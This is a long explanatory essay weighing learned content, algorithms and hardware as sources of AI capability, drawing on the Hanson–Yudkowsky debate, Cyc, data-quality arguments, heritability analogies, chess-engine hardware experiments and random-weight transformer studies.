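Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) proposes a test in which a model is trained on text without any linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks in its input and asked to go beyond them. He predicts it would fail. A transformer processes each token through a fixed series of layers, and within one pass nothing flows from a later layer back to an earlier one. Some ideas have to be understood before others, as matrices do before eigenvectors, and a long enough chain of new ideas would need more layers than the model has. A student can follow such a chain because the connections in her brain change over several weeks, while the model's weights stay the same.

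One reply was that a model can write down its conclusions, which its early layers can then read on the next pass. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more textbook material. He proposed an experiment, which nobody had run at the time.

Language models have also produced new results in mathematics, which is some evidence against a ceiling near existing human knowledge. Byrnes replies that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand these results using concepts they already have.

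*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes his reading of the brain. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. The essay explains most of this gap without assuming that the brain uses an algorithm AI lacks. People bring a great deal of earlier learning to any new task. In one experiment, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed over twenty when the researchers disguised its objects. The brain also has around 150 trillion connections, and larger models need less data to reach the same performance.

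Size alone is unlikely to be enough. Under DeepMind's formula for pretraining loss, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 4.3 after training on 100 million tokens, more than twice Gopher's, though this extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. Children also learn from sight, sound and touch, which could supply much of the missing data, but Byrnes objects that people who are both deaf and blind are about as intelligent as anyone else.

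Byrnes and the essay disagree most sharply about driving. Teenagers learn to drive in around thirty hours, but only after some eighteen years of other experience. Byrnes says that no existing general algorithm could spend eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive that fast. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied real driving.

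Greenblatt accepts that intelligence may have a simple core but doubts that this makes it quick to build. The essentials of today's language models would fit in a thirty-page guide, but working them out took many years of research. Greenblatt also expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient and need huge amounts of compute, with training on a single gaming chip becoming possible only much later.

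## The case that learned content is the main source

A thirty-page guide to building a language model would contain no chemistry, French or contract law, yet the finished model can answer questions about all three. On the content view, the model is capable because it has learned this material. A powerful mind is mostly a large stock of knowledge, routines and strategies, and its overall design matters much less.

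Robin Hanson defended this view against Yudkowsky. In the definitions Issa Rice records on Issawiki, a system's content is its small modular features, and its architecture is its most important, least modular ones. A modular feature, such as a fact about balloons or a standard chess opening, is one that someone can add or replace without disturbing much else. Hanson also compared minds with cities. Cities improve gradually because their parts depend on each other in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole city at once. He expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

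Hanson summarised his reasons in *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate in 2011. He thought most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, had succeeded by combining many small contributions. He expected machines to become superintelligent eventually, but mainly through "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture as a minor addition. His position therefore overlaps with the case for compute.

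Yudkowsky argued for powerful designs partly by pointing out that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Hanson replied that this could reflect a general difference in brain chemistry, or the tendency of able people to have children together. Neither explanation requires able people to have a differently designed brain. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that most of the value in tools comes from the more specialised ones, and that intelligence is probably also a collection of many tools, none fully general.

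### Cyc, a mind built by hand

Hanson drew on the experience of Douglas Lenat, who built the program Eurisko around 1980. Eurisko searched for new rules of thumb and won tournaments with tactics that human players had overlooked. But Lenat's programs kept stalling once they had exhausted the rules he gave them. He concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge.

In 1984 Lenat's team began writing down common knowledge by hand in a system called Cyc. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat blamed AI's slow progress on the lack of the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share. To record that Bob is an engineer, the team would link an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers through a relation such as "works as". If Cyc also recorded that engineers are people and that people have birthdays, a reasoning program could conclude that Bob has a birthday.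 Once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it was supposed to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

Lenat and Ramanathan Guha wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck in AI. They dismissed work on architecture, implementation and representation as "empty AIR" and said they changed Cyc's code only when it could not handle a new piece of knowledge. Cyc's database eventually held about 25 million statements.

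Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and suggested a way to test it. If knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge. He also expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could learn from ordinary writing, because Cyc was far more structured. Yudkowsky did not accept this. Contrary to Hanson's expectations, language models learned from ordinary writing, and the leading ones never needed Cyc.

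Yudkowsky's main objection was that Cyc's words meant nothing to Cyc. If you replace the English labels with arbitrary codes, "the cat is on the mat" could become "G1757 has relation G1758 to G1759", which could equally describe a dog under a sofa. One reader replied, using an idea from code-breaking, that adding the shape of G1757's pupils to the database would rule out dogs, and that enough such statements would leave only one interpretation, though finding it might take enormous computing power.

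The reader's answer describes language models fairly well. Their tokens are arbitrary numbers too, and training finds the patterns that connect them, but this takes a great deal of text. At ten tokens per statement, Cyc's database would contain 250 million tokens, while leading models train on tens of trillions, roughly 100,000 times as many. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc still did not learn fast, and wondered whether it had too little content or Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format. Cyc's failure is strong evidence against writing knowledge by hand, but only weak evidence against the importance of knowledge.

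### Two meanings of "content"

Rice found it hard to tell whether Hanson's "content" means hand-coded knowledge or knowledge that a system acquires in training. Hanson's support for Cyc suggests hand-coded knowledge. So does his claim, recorded on Issawiki, that even with the right architecture and a lot of raw data, a system needs considerable content to make sense of the data. He gave the example of babies, whose genes already direct their attention to certain kinds of information. But when Hanson described a good mind as having "lots of things it knows, routines, strategies", he could have meant either kind.

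The evidence so far is against the hand-coded reading. Rice worked out that, under this reading, progress would come from adding more and more knowledge to programs by hand, so source code that was small and stayed small would count against it. Production code is much longer than microgpt's 200 lines, but most of a large model's knowledge still comes from training.

The other reading has held up much better, since a large model's trained weights take up millions of times as much space as the essential code. But it isn't enough to establish Hanson's claim. Rice pointed out that a simple learning program can produce a complicated trained model, and that the simple program may still be the important part. In Rice's view, Hanson overlooked this when he cited the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Norvig had argued, against the linguist Noam Chomsky, that language consists of many messy details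 and has no simple, elegant theory. A short program could still learn all those details and store them in the trained model.

Hanson's view also rules out a master trick for learning or producing content. But predicting the next token has turned out to be quite close to a master trick for learning what people have already written, because the same procedure works for names, law and chemistry. Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and his critics is about whether a comparable trick exists for producing new knowledge.

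### Whose predictions were better?

In 2023 a blogger compared the predictions from the debate with what had happened since, and concluded that Hanson had done slightly better. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied with his own verdicts, which agreed with the blogger's about compute but about little else.

| Claim | Better prediction, according to the blogger | Better prediction, according to Christiano |
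|---|---|---|
| Cyc was a promising approach | Yudkowsky, who rejected it | No verdict |
| AI systems can easily share what they have learned | Hanson, who expected this | Yudkowsky, who doubted it |
| Powerful AI takes a great deal of compute | Hanson | Hanson |
| AI needs the knowledge people have built up | Too unclear to call | Hanson |
| Simple, general designs work across many subjects | Too unclear to call | Yudkowsky |

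The fourth claim is the closest to the content view. AlphaGo Zero counts against it because it learned Go without human games, though Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools that improve quickly without much content. Two other systems support the claim: DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which started from human games, and GPT-4, which developers trained on a large share of everything people have written. The blogger also noted that Google's PaLM 2 paper lists 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture but fewer than for computing infrastructure.

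Christiano thought the evidence favoured Hanson because the most useful systems, except for game-playing programs, relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not create new knowledge. His point about imitation still has force, but language models have since produced new mathematics, so his point about new knowledge is weaker than it was in 2023.

The dispute about sharing bears on whether learned content is modular. If a model's knowledge consists of separate items, developers should be able to move them from one model to another. The blogger argued that developers already do something like this. For example, they adapt language models to handle images, and can sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. Christiano replied that developers mostly train new models from scratch and throw the old ones away, which he thought would be surprising if Hanson were right. Other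 readers added that averaging works only if the two models began with the same weights and shared their early training.

Distillation also transfers ability from one model to another, but the second model has to learn the material again in its own weights. Hanson's picture of small, separable pieces therefore fits Cyc's database better than a trained network.

Yudkowsky concluded that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed to generalise. But he was also surprised by how fast such systems improved with more compute, which Hanson had emphasised more.

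### Better data as hidden progress

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has made a more recent version of the case, about training data. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers whatever compute cannot explain. Millidge argues that much of this "algorithmic progress" is better data, and that data should be a separate category.

Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from fairly random web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to the tasks developers use to test models. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled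 it for an exam since birth. He thinks Llama 2 would probably do better on material that developers don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

The comparison does not isolate data quality, because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, while Llama 2 had 2 trillion. For models of the same size, that means 18 times as much training compute. With the corrected constants for DeepMind's scaling formula, the extra tokens alone would lower the loss by about 0.043, even if they were no better than Llama 2's. This is most of the 0.053 reduction that Chinchilla would get from ten times more compute. Millidge's example therefore cannot establish that quality mattered more, though he could still be right, since scores on mathematics and code tests can improve far more than average loss.

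Millidge also points to spending on training data. By his account, Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions, answers and worked reasoning for these companies. Developers also pay for detailed copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, in which models can practise using a browser. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists helped to write rules by hand. Specialists are still paid to supply knowledge, as Lenat planned, but they now supply it as examples, which training turns into weights.

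Millidge also thinks that if developers must pay experts to cover one skill after another, the models probably lack the core ability to learn that a general AI would need. This is close to Byrnes's view, and it shows that someone can believe data is important without believing that more data will be enough.

Millidge offers little evidence and says his argument is "theoretically just vibes", though he is fairly sure of it from experience in the field. He acknowledges some real algorithmic advances, especially reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This also depended on data, because pretraining had to make models good enough to solve some of the problems before there were any successes to reward.

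Millidge proposes an experiment to test his claim. Researchers would train a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture, each with the training recipe of its time, on both a 2022 dataset and a 2025 dataset, using the same compute for all four models. He would be right if the two models trained on 2025 data were clearly the best, whatever their architecture, and wrong if the newer architecture and recipe made the larger difference on both datasets. He strongly expects the data to matter more.

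The result would depend on which tests the researchers used, since 2025 data would have an advantage on tests that its makers had in mind. Much of the newer data is also text that other models generated. A gain from such text comes partly from the compute and algorithms used to build those models, so even in this experiment, some of the effect of compute and algorithms would be counted as an effect of data.

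### AI as a way of passing on culture

Millidge treats data as an input that developers can improve. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a group of social and computer scientists, go further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They see the recorded knowledge of other people as the main thing a large model offers, and they compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered.

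They compare models with markets to explain what a model adds. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without having to know which mine has closed. The price is useful even though it leaves out nearly all the detail. In the same way, a large model is an incomplete summary of an enormous body of text and images. Unlike a library catalogue, it can also rearrange what it summarises, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

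Farrell and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are powerful but "are not really the key to the models' success". They expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

This explains well why a model can write a cover letter, but not as well how Claude adds 36 and 59, since the two parallel calculations it uses probably did not come from anyone's written instructions. Training on human text can therefore produce methods that the text does not describe. Reinforcement learning takes models further from the text, because it rewards any attempt that succeeds, including one that no person has written down. Farrell and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning, but mainly the kind that uses human ratings, which fits their account better.

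*AI as Social Technology*, a more recent essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, builds on their work and argues that people who expect large models to turn into agents with motives of their own misunderstand what kind of thing these models are. But where a system's abilities come from doesn't determine whether it is an agent, since a person who learned everything from books would still be one.

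### Does the learning procedure matter?

The obvious objection to the content view is that knowledge is useless to a system that cannot absorb it. Much of the web and many scanned books already existed in 2008, but no program at the time could turn them into anything like a modern language model. In the discussion of Cyc that year, one reader compared its database to a dollar bill on an island where nobody has seen money. Just as the bill has value only among people who trade with it, a string of symbols is knowledge only for a system that can use it. Yudkowsky added that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

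Those who see learned content as the main source of capability can reply that a learning procedure is necessary but that several work about equally well. If so, the choice of procedure explains little about what a model can do. Most new optimizers and other refinements bring only small gains, which gives this reply some support.

But the switch from LSTMs to transformers made a large difference, which grows with scale. The reply therefore holds for choices between variants of the transformer, which nearly all leading language models now use. Among those models, differences in data may well matter more than differences in design. The reply does not hold for the change from the methods of 2008 to those of today, because the procedure itself became much better at learning from text, with the help of far more compute.

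Hanson later gave architecture more credit. In *AI Architecture*, written after large language models became prominent, he observed that AI developers repeatedly start over with new architectures instead of building on old ones. He took this as a sign that architecture had probably contributed substantially to performance, though less than hardware. He also thought it "pretty clear" that more hardware and data alone would not turn language models into AI with a wide range of human-level abilities. He saw the open question as how soon people would find the architectural innovations needed to do it.

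## The case that the three cannot be ranked, tested on chess

Hanson later gave hardware, architecture and data each some of the credit. A more radical view is that nobody can divide the credit, because hardware, software and learned parameters produce capability jointly. On this view, asking which contributes most is like asking whether a rectangle's area comes more from its length or its width.

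The psychologist Donald Hebb made this comparison in a 1958 textbook to dismiss the claim that intelligence is 80% heredity and 20% environment. He wrote that, taken literally, the claim means a man who never had the chance to learn a language would still have 80% of his problem-solving ability. Tredoux (2019), in *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles*, quotes the passage to attack it.

### Bricks and mortar

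In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained when an outcome can be divided among its causes. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would not show who contributed more. Chips, code and data are like bricks and mortar because they do different jobs.

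One way around the problem is to ask instead what causes differences. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, a textbook illustration, shows two groups of rectangles. In one group the areas differ because the lengths differ, and in the other because the widths differ. Geneticists ask the same kind of question when they estimate heritability, the proportion of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences.

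Lewontin objected that the answer holds only for the population studied. Suppose one strain of a plant grows taller in the cold and another grows taller in the heat. In a cold region, the choice of strain seems to matter a great deal, even though the two strains may be equally tall on average across all temperatures. Lewontin's real example was fruit flies, in which many genetic types changed rank when researchers compared how well their larvae survived at three temperatures.

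He thought geneticists should study the result of every combination of genes and environment, which they call the norm of reaction. The equivalent for AI would be a table showing how well each algorithm performs with each amount of compute. A single percentage can replace such a table only if the effects simply add, for example if one strain is two centimetres taller than the other at every temperature.

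Most philosophers of biology agree with Lewontin that heritability figures are a poor guide to causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*. The philosopher Neven Sesardic is the most forceful dissenter. Part of the dispute is whether interactions between genes and environment are large or negligible, which experiments can help settle. Experiments can also help settle how large the interactions between hardware, software and learned parameters are in AI.

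Tredoux raises a different objection, that two things can be equally necessary without being equally important. If Hercules stands on a scale with a bee on his nose, both add to the reading, but Hercules adds far more. Tredoux argues that the same is true when factors are multiplied, because logarithms turn products into sums.

Using logarithms to divide credit for a single rectangle's area between its sides does not work, because the shares depend on the unit. In a field of 3 by 4 metres, the shorter side supplies 44% of the logarithm of the area, but 49% if the field is measured in centimetres. Chips and code are even harder to compare because they have no common unit. The method does work for growth. If a field becomes twice as long and three times as wide, those factors are the same in any unit, and the increase in width did more to enlarge the field.

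### When credit depends on order

Researchers can put algorithms and compute on one scale by asking how much extra compute would match the benefit of a new algorithm. Suppose compute grows 100-fold and a new algorithm is worth a 10-fold increase in compute at any scale. Together they are worth a 1,000-fold increase in compute. The base-10 logarithms are 2 for compute and 1 for the algorithm, so compute gets two thirds of the credit and the algorithm gets one third. This split is the same whichever came first.

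Now suppose that the algorithm gives a 10-fold gain with the old amount of compute and a 50-fold gain with the new amount. Some improvements to language models do become more valuable with scale in this way. The total gain is 100 × 50, or 5,000-fold. If compute grows first, it is credited with a 100-fold gain and the algorithm with 50-fold. If the algorithm comes first, it is credited with only 10-fold, and compute is credited with 500-fold for raising the total from 10 to 5,000.

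| | Credit to compute | Credit to the algorithm | Algorithm's share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows first | 100 | 50 | 46% |
| Algorithm comes first | 500 | 10 | 27% |
| Shapley value | 224 | 22 | 36% |

The last row uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It takes every order in which the members could have joined, records how much each one added on joining, and averages the results. Since the gains here multiply, the average is over their logarithms. The algorithm gets √(10 × 50), or about 22, and compute gets √(100 × 500), or about 224, which multiply to the total gain of 5,000. The method splits the extra factor of 5 that appears only when compute and the algorithm are combined, giving each of them √5.

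The Shapley value is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do. In this example it credits the algorithm with a factor of 22, but a company would gain a factor of 10 with the old computers or 50 with the new ones. The calculation also requires results for every combination of old and new chips, code and data. That means eight systems, and developers usually build only a few of them.

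Hardware and software can sometimes be ranked even when they interact. In this example, compute leads in both orders, and only the size of its lead changes. But if a 30-fold increase in compute had raised the algorithm's value to 50, the order would determine which ranked higher. The algorithm would lead by 50 to 30 if compute came first, and compute would lead by 150 to 10 if the algorithm came first. Showing that hardware and software can't be ranked therefore requires showing that they interact strongly enough to reverse the ranking.

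### The hardware lottery

The value of an algorithm can depend on the kind of chip it runs on as well as the amount of compute. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, coined the term "hardware lottery" in a 2020 paper of the same name. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are just as good.

Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, the backwards calculation that microgpt uses to adjust its weights. But ordinary processors run instructions more or less one at a time and fetch data through a narrow channel, so they are poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Engineers built some special chips in the 1980s and 1990s, but many were better suited to rule-based AI, and without a consumer market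 the projects could not pay for themselves.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers developed for video games and animation, happened to be good at doing many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. Hooker compares two projects that solved the task of recognising cats. A Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012, while another team needed only two cores and four GPUs a year later.

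LISP and Prolog, the standard languages of AI until the mid-1990s, were good for writing logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this also helped keep rule-based AI popular for so long.

Moravec had blamed slow progress on too little computing power. Hooker argues that the power also has to be of the right kind. This complicates Sutton's advice to choose methods that make good use of compute, because the chips that companies sell partly determine which methods do. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware, which weakens her argument. Capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision, were difficult to train on chips that specialise in standard operations, but they might have failed anyway. Neural networks are a better example because the same basic idea worked poorly on one kind of chip and well on another,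 although chips were also getting faster.

Genetics has a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tall, athletic children, who are more likely to end up in basketball training. Anyone who credits all of their skill to their genes is counting the training as genetic. Similarly, transformers run well on GPUs, which made it worthwhile to spend more on training them. If we credit the transformer with all the gains that followed, we count a good deal of compute as algorithmic progress.

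Chip designers have since adapted their products to neural networks, but slowly. A new generation of chips takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, according to a 2019 estimate that Hooker cites, so companies design for models that already have customers. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) says that, as a result, algorithms are designed around older hardware while chips are designed for current models. Its ten-year plan is to design the two together, with the aim of making AI training and use 1,000 times more efficient. Moving data now takes more energy than calculating with it, so the plan calls for chips that stack memory and processors in layers, and for models that need less memory and can work with less precise numbers. The paper says joint design is still far from mainstream.

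Joint design would make credit even harder to divide. Suppose a new chip handles low-precision numbers twice as fast, and a new training method lets models use them without losing accuracy. Neither saves time alone, because a model that needs full precision can't use the chip's faster arithmetic and the method is no faster on the old chip. Together they double the speed, but the whole gain appears when the second is added, so the second seems to deserve all the credit.

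### Old and new chess engines

Chess is one of the few fields in which people have tested combinations of old and new parts. A chess program, or engine, has a search that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation that estimates who is winning in each position the search reaches. The search is code, while the evaluation can be code or a trained network. Faster hardware lets the engine examine more positions.

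Elo ratings measure the effect of changing any of these. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

In 2020, a researcher who writes online as Hippke tested how well a modern chess engine would play on old computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a leading engine with a hand-written evaluation, and slower versions of itself and older engines. Hippke simulated slower machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, an ordinary PC processor from 1994. IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in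 1997.

Better software was worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gap shrank on even slower machines, where any algorithm can do little computation in the time available. The test kept Stockfish's memory at a modern size, so it may overstate how well Stockfish would have performed on the oldest computers.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered a prize for also running the test in the other direction. He wanted to separate software that is better on any computer from software that is only better adapted to large ones. A new engine that keeps its advantage with little compute is better on any computer, but if the advantage appears only on modern machines, much of the progress is adaptation.

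Hippke responded with *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), which compares Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13. Since 8 is 2³ and 32 is 2⁵, hardware accounts for three eighths of the improvement on a logarithmic scale and the engine for five eighths. Slowing Stockfish 13 down to match Stockfish 3 gave a similar factor of about 30, though Hippke played only ten games that way. If the two factors really are this close, the hardware and engine improvements nearly multiply, so it is meaningful to divide the credit between them over this period.

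The shares are less clear in rating points. Eight times more compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a list that compares many engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing its versions against each other. Hippke's games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the engines had no opening books or endgame tables.

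Over a longer period the interaction is much larger. Hippke also ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern machine with the same time and memory for both. Rebel lost all but 18 of 1,911 games and drew the rest, which implies a rating of about 2,689. It had been rated 2,415 on a 1994 PC. Combining this with the earlier test gives a rough version of Lewontin's table:

| | On a 1994 PC | On a modern PC | Gain from hardware |
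|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 | 274 |
| Stockfish | about 2,850 | 3,630 | about 780 |
| Gain from the engine | about 435 | 941 | |

The total gain is 1,215 points. Hardware gets 23% of the credit if it changes first and 64% if the engine changes first. Which of the two gets more credit depends on the order, as in the example with a 30-fold increase in compute.

The 2,850 rating is for Stockfish 8, while the other Stockfish rating is for version 13, and the time limits also differed. A newer Stockfish would probably have scored above 2,850 on the old PC. If it had reached about 3,020, the second order would split the credit equally, so the reversal is not certain. Even then, better hardware would raise Stockfish's rating by twice as much as Rebel's.

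Christiano drew a similar conclusion from Hippke's results. Using software from twenty years later, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while later hardware would have let it win for less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware had improved more. But software looks far more important if the goal is to play as well as engines did in 2015, because running the old engines on faster machines can't practically make them that strong.

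### Replacing the evaluation with a trained network

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced a large part of its hand-written code with learned parameters. Experts had written the old evaluation as a collection of chess concepts and tuned it through many test games. The new one, NNUE, is a small neural network that learned from engine evaluations of millions of positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the change added more than 80 Elo points in a test of 60,000 games, equivalent to an expected score of at least 61% against the old version.

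Both versions had the same thinking time, so the one with the network won despite being slower. Lichess, a chess website, found that on its typical processors an engine with the network examines about 2.25 million positions in the time the old one takes to examine 4 million, or 44% fewer. The network's evaluations were accurate enough to make up for the difference.

This is the closest thing in chess to a test of learned parameters alone, but the developers also had to write code for the network, and they retuned the rest of the engine around it. The Stockfish team reported that this retuning helped the next full release, Stockfish 12, win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. The design also had to suit the hardware. A chess move changes only a few squares, so NNUE updates only the affected parts of its calculation, which makes it fast on an ordinary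 processor.

Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network, is better suited to GPUs. On modern machines, networks of its kind can outplay engines with hand-written evaluations. But Hippke found that on a Pentium from the 1990s, Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. Which engine is better therefore depends on the computer, just as which strain of plant is better can depend on the temperature.

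The first network's 80-point gain was also modest by Stockfish's standards, since the Stockfish team put the engine's average progress between 2016 and 2021 at about the same amount each year. Later networks improved on it. The one in Stockfish 14 had a new design and was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more evaluated by Stockfish.

### Grandmaster chess without search

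In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and removed the search. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* describes a transformer with 270 million weights that estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without working through the possible replies. Against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level, though its rating against other programs was about 2,300. Lichess ratings are not comparable with the ones in Hippke's tests.

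The network learned from the positions in 10 million games. Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in each position, producing about 15 billion examples. At 50 milliseconds per example, this would take a single processor about 24 years. Stockfish did the searching in advance, and the transformer learned to predict the results instead of searching during the game.

The finished player's ability is in its weights, which replaced a procedure that programmers had spent decades improving. Stockfish's search code and the compute that ran it were a large part of the cause of that ability, and Stockfish's own networks had learned partly from Leela. This kind of learning from another system, called distillation, makes the three components hard to separate even in principle, because the weights of one system contain the results of another system's software and hardware.

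### How far chess generalises

Chess may be an unusual test case. One reader of Christiano's proposal argued that people can compare engines across decades only because chess programs improved slowly, through many small tricks. On other problems, a single paper has cut the compute needed by twenty orders of magnitude, and on some that people solved early, nearly all later progress has come from hardware. An average over such different cases would not be a useful figure for AI as a whole.

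Results vary in other subjects. Fichte and colleagues ran a similar contest in 2020 on SAT solving, which means finding values that make a long logical formula true. New programs on twenty-year-old computers did slightly better than twenty-year-old programs on new computers, so hardware and software had contributed about equally. Another reader noted that in Go, the modern engine KataGo reaches a strong amateur level on one processor core with barely any search, while older engines could not reach that level even on large clusters. The reader mostly credited hardware that made large neural networks practical, since the search methods in old and new engines come from much the same research.

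Measuring progress in Elo also affects how much credit hardware gets. Hippke estimated that doubling an engine's compute adds about 300 points when the engine has very little compute, but only about 30 after ten more doublings. Hardware's share of the Elo gains therefore falls as engines get stronger, even if computers keep improving at the same rate. Measuring progress in compute instead avoids this problem, but fails when no amount of compute would bring the old engine up to the new one's level.

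Chess engines differ from language models most in training. Hippke's tests changed only the compute that engines used during a game. They did not count the compute used to build the engines, such as that for the millions of test games Stockfish's developers play to check proposed changes, or for the positions that train its networks. Leaving this out may be reasonable for an engine with a hand-written evaluation. But a language model gets most of its ability from training, so running an old model on faster chips would mostly give the same answers sooner. To repeat Hippke's experiment properly with language models, researchers would have to retrain an old design with modern amounts of compute.

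## What happens when one component is swapped and the rest stay fixed

Retraining a large model costs too much for most comparisons, but changing one part of a finished system is often cheap. Researchers can replace its weights with random numbers, move it to other chips or put different code around it, and then repeat the test. If the score collapses, the ability depended on the part they changed. These tests provide much less evidence about what produced the ability.

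### Random weights

With random weights, microgpt predicts no better than chance. The same is true of a large language model, which spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary. The code alone therefore seems to supply no ability.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) found an exception. They built small transformers with random weights and froze the middle layers, which do most of the calculation. They trained only the input layers, which turn tokens and positions into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the last list into scores for the next token. Training could therefore change how the network encoded a problem and read off the answer, but not the calculation in between.

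| Task | Only input and output layers trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199 | 100% | 100% |
| Find the value that goes with a given marker in a list | 100% | 100% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Tell whether parentheses balance | 100% | 92.3% |
| Recall 262,144 random facts | 4.5% | 80.5% |
| Predict the text of simple stories (loss, lower is better) | 2.64 | 1.35 |

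The partly random networks could do arithmetic because a wide random network performs many different calculations at once, and training the input layers can find an encoding that makes use of a suitable one. For the remainder task, the learned encoding arranged the numbers in circles, like the dials in Llama. Width was essential, since a partly random network with lists of 16 numbers per token instead of 1,024 got only 1.3% of these sums right, while a fully trained network of the same size got 97.2%. The encoding mattered too, because a network with only its output layer trained got only 0.4% of new sums right.

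The transformer design contributes something. A fully trained LSTM with lists of the same length got only 53% of the ten-digit additions right. But the design supplied almost no knowledge. In the memory test, the partly random network had 40% as many trainable weights as the fully trained one but stored only 6% as much. On the stories, it typically gave the right token a probability of 7%, compared with 26% after full training. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense, such as one in which a boy "saw a loud noise coming from the tower".

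These networks had only two to four layers, so the results do not show what a random network of modern size could do. The method also seems inefficient. Zhong and Andreas trained random networks, which used lists of 512 numbers, to imitate smaller networks. The error rose sharply once the smaller network's lists had more than about 12 numbers.

### Other chips, fewer digits and more attempts

Any suitable chip can do the multiplications and additions in a model's code, so moving the weights to another chip changes the speed and cost far more than the answers. The answers can still differ slightly, because computers round their results and different chips add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which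 rounds to 1,010.

Small numerical differences in a model's computation matter when two possible next tokens are almost tied. The model may then pick a different token, and the rest of a long answer can change with it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the type and number of GPUs and the number of questions it processed together.

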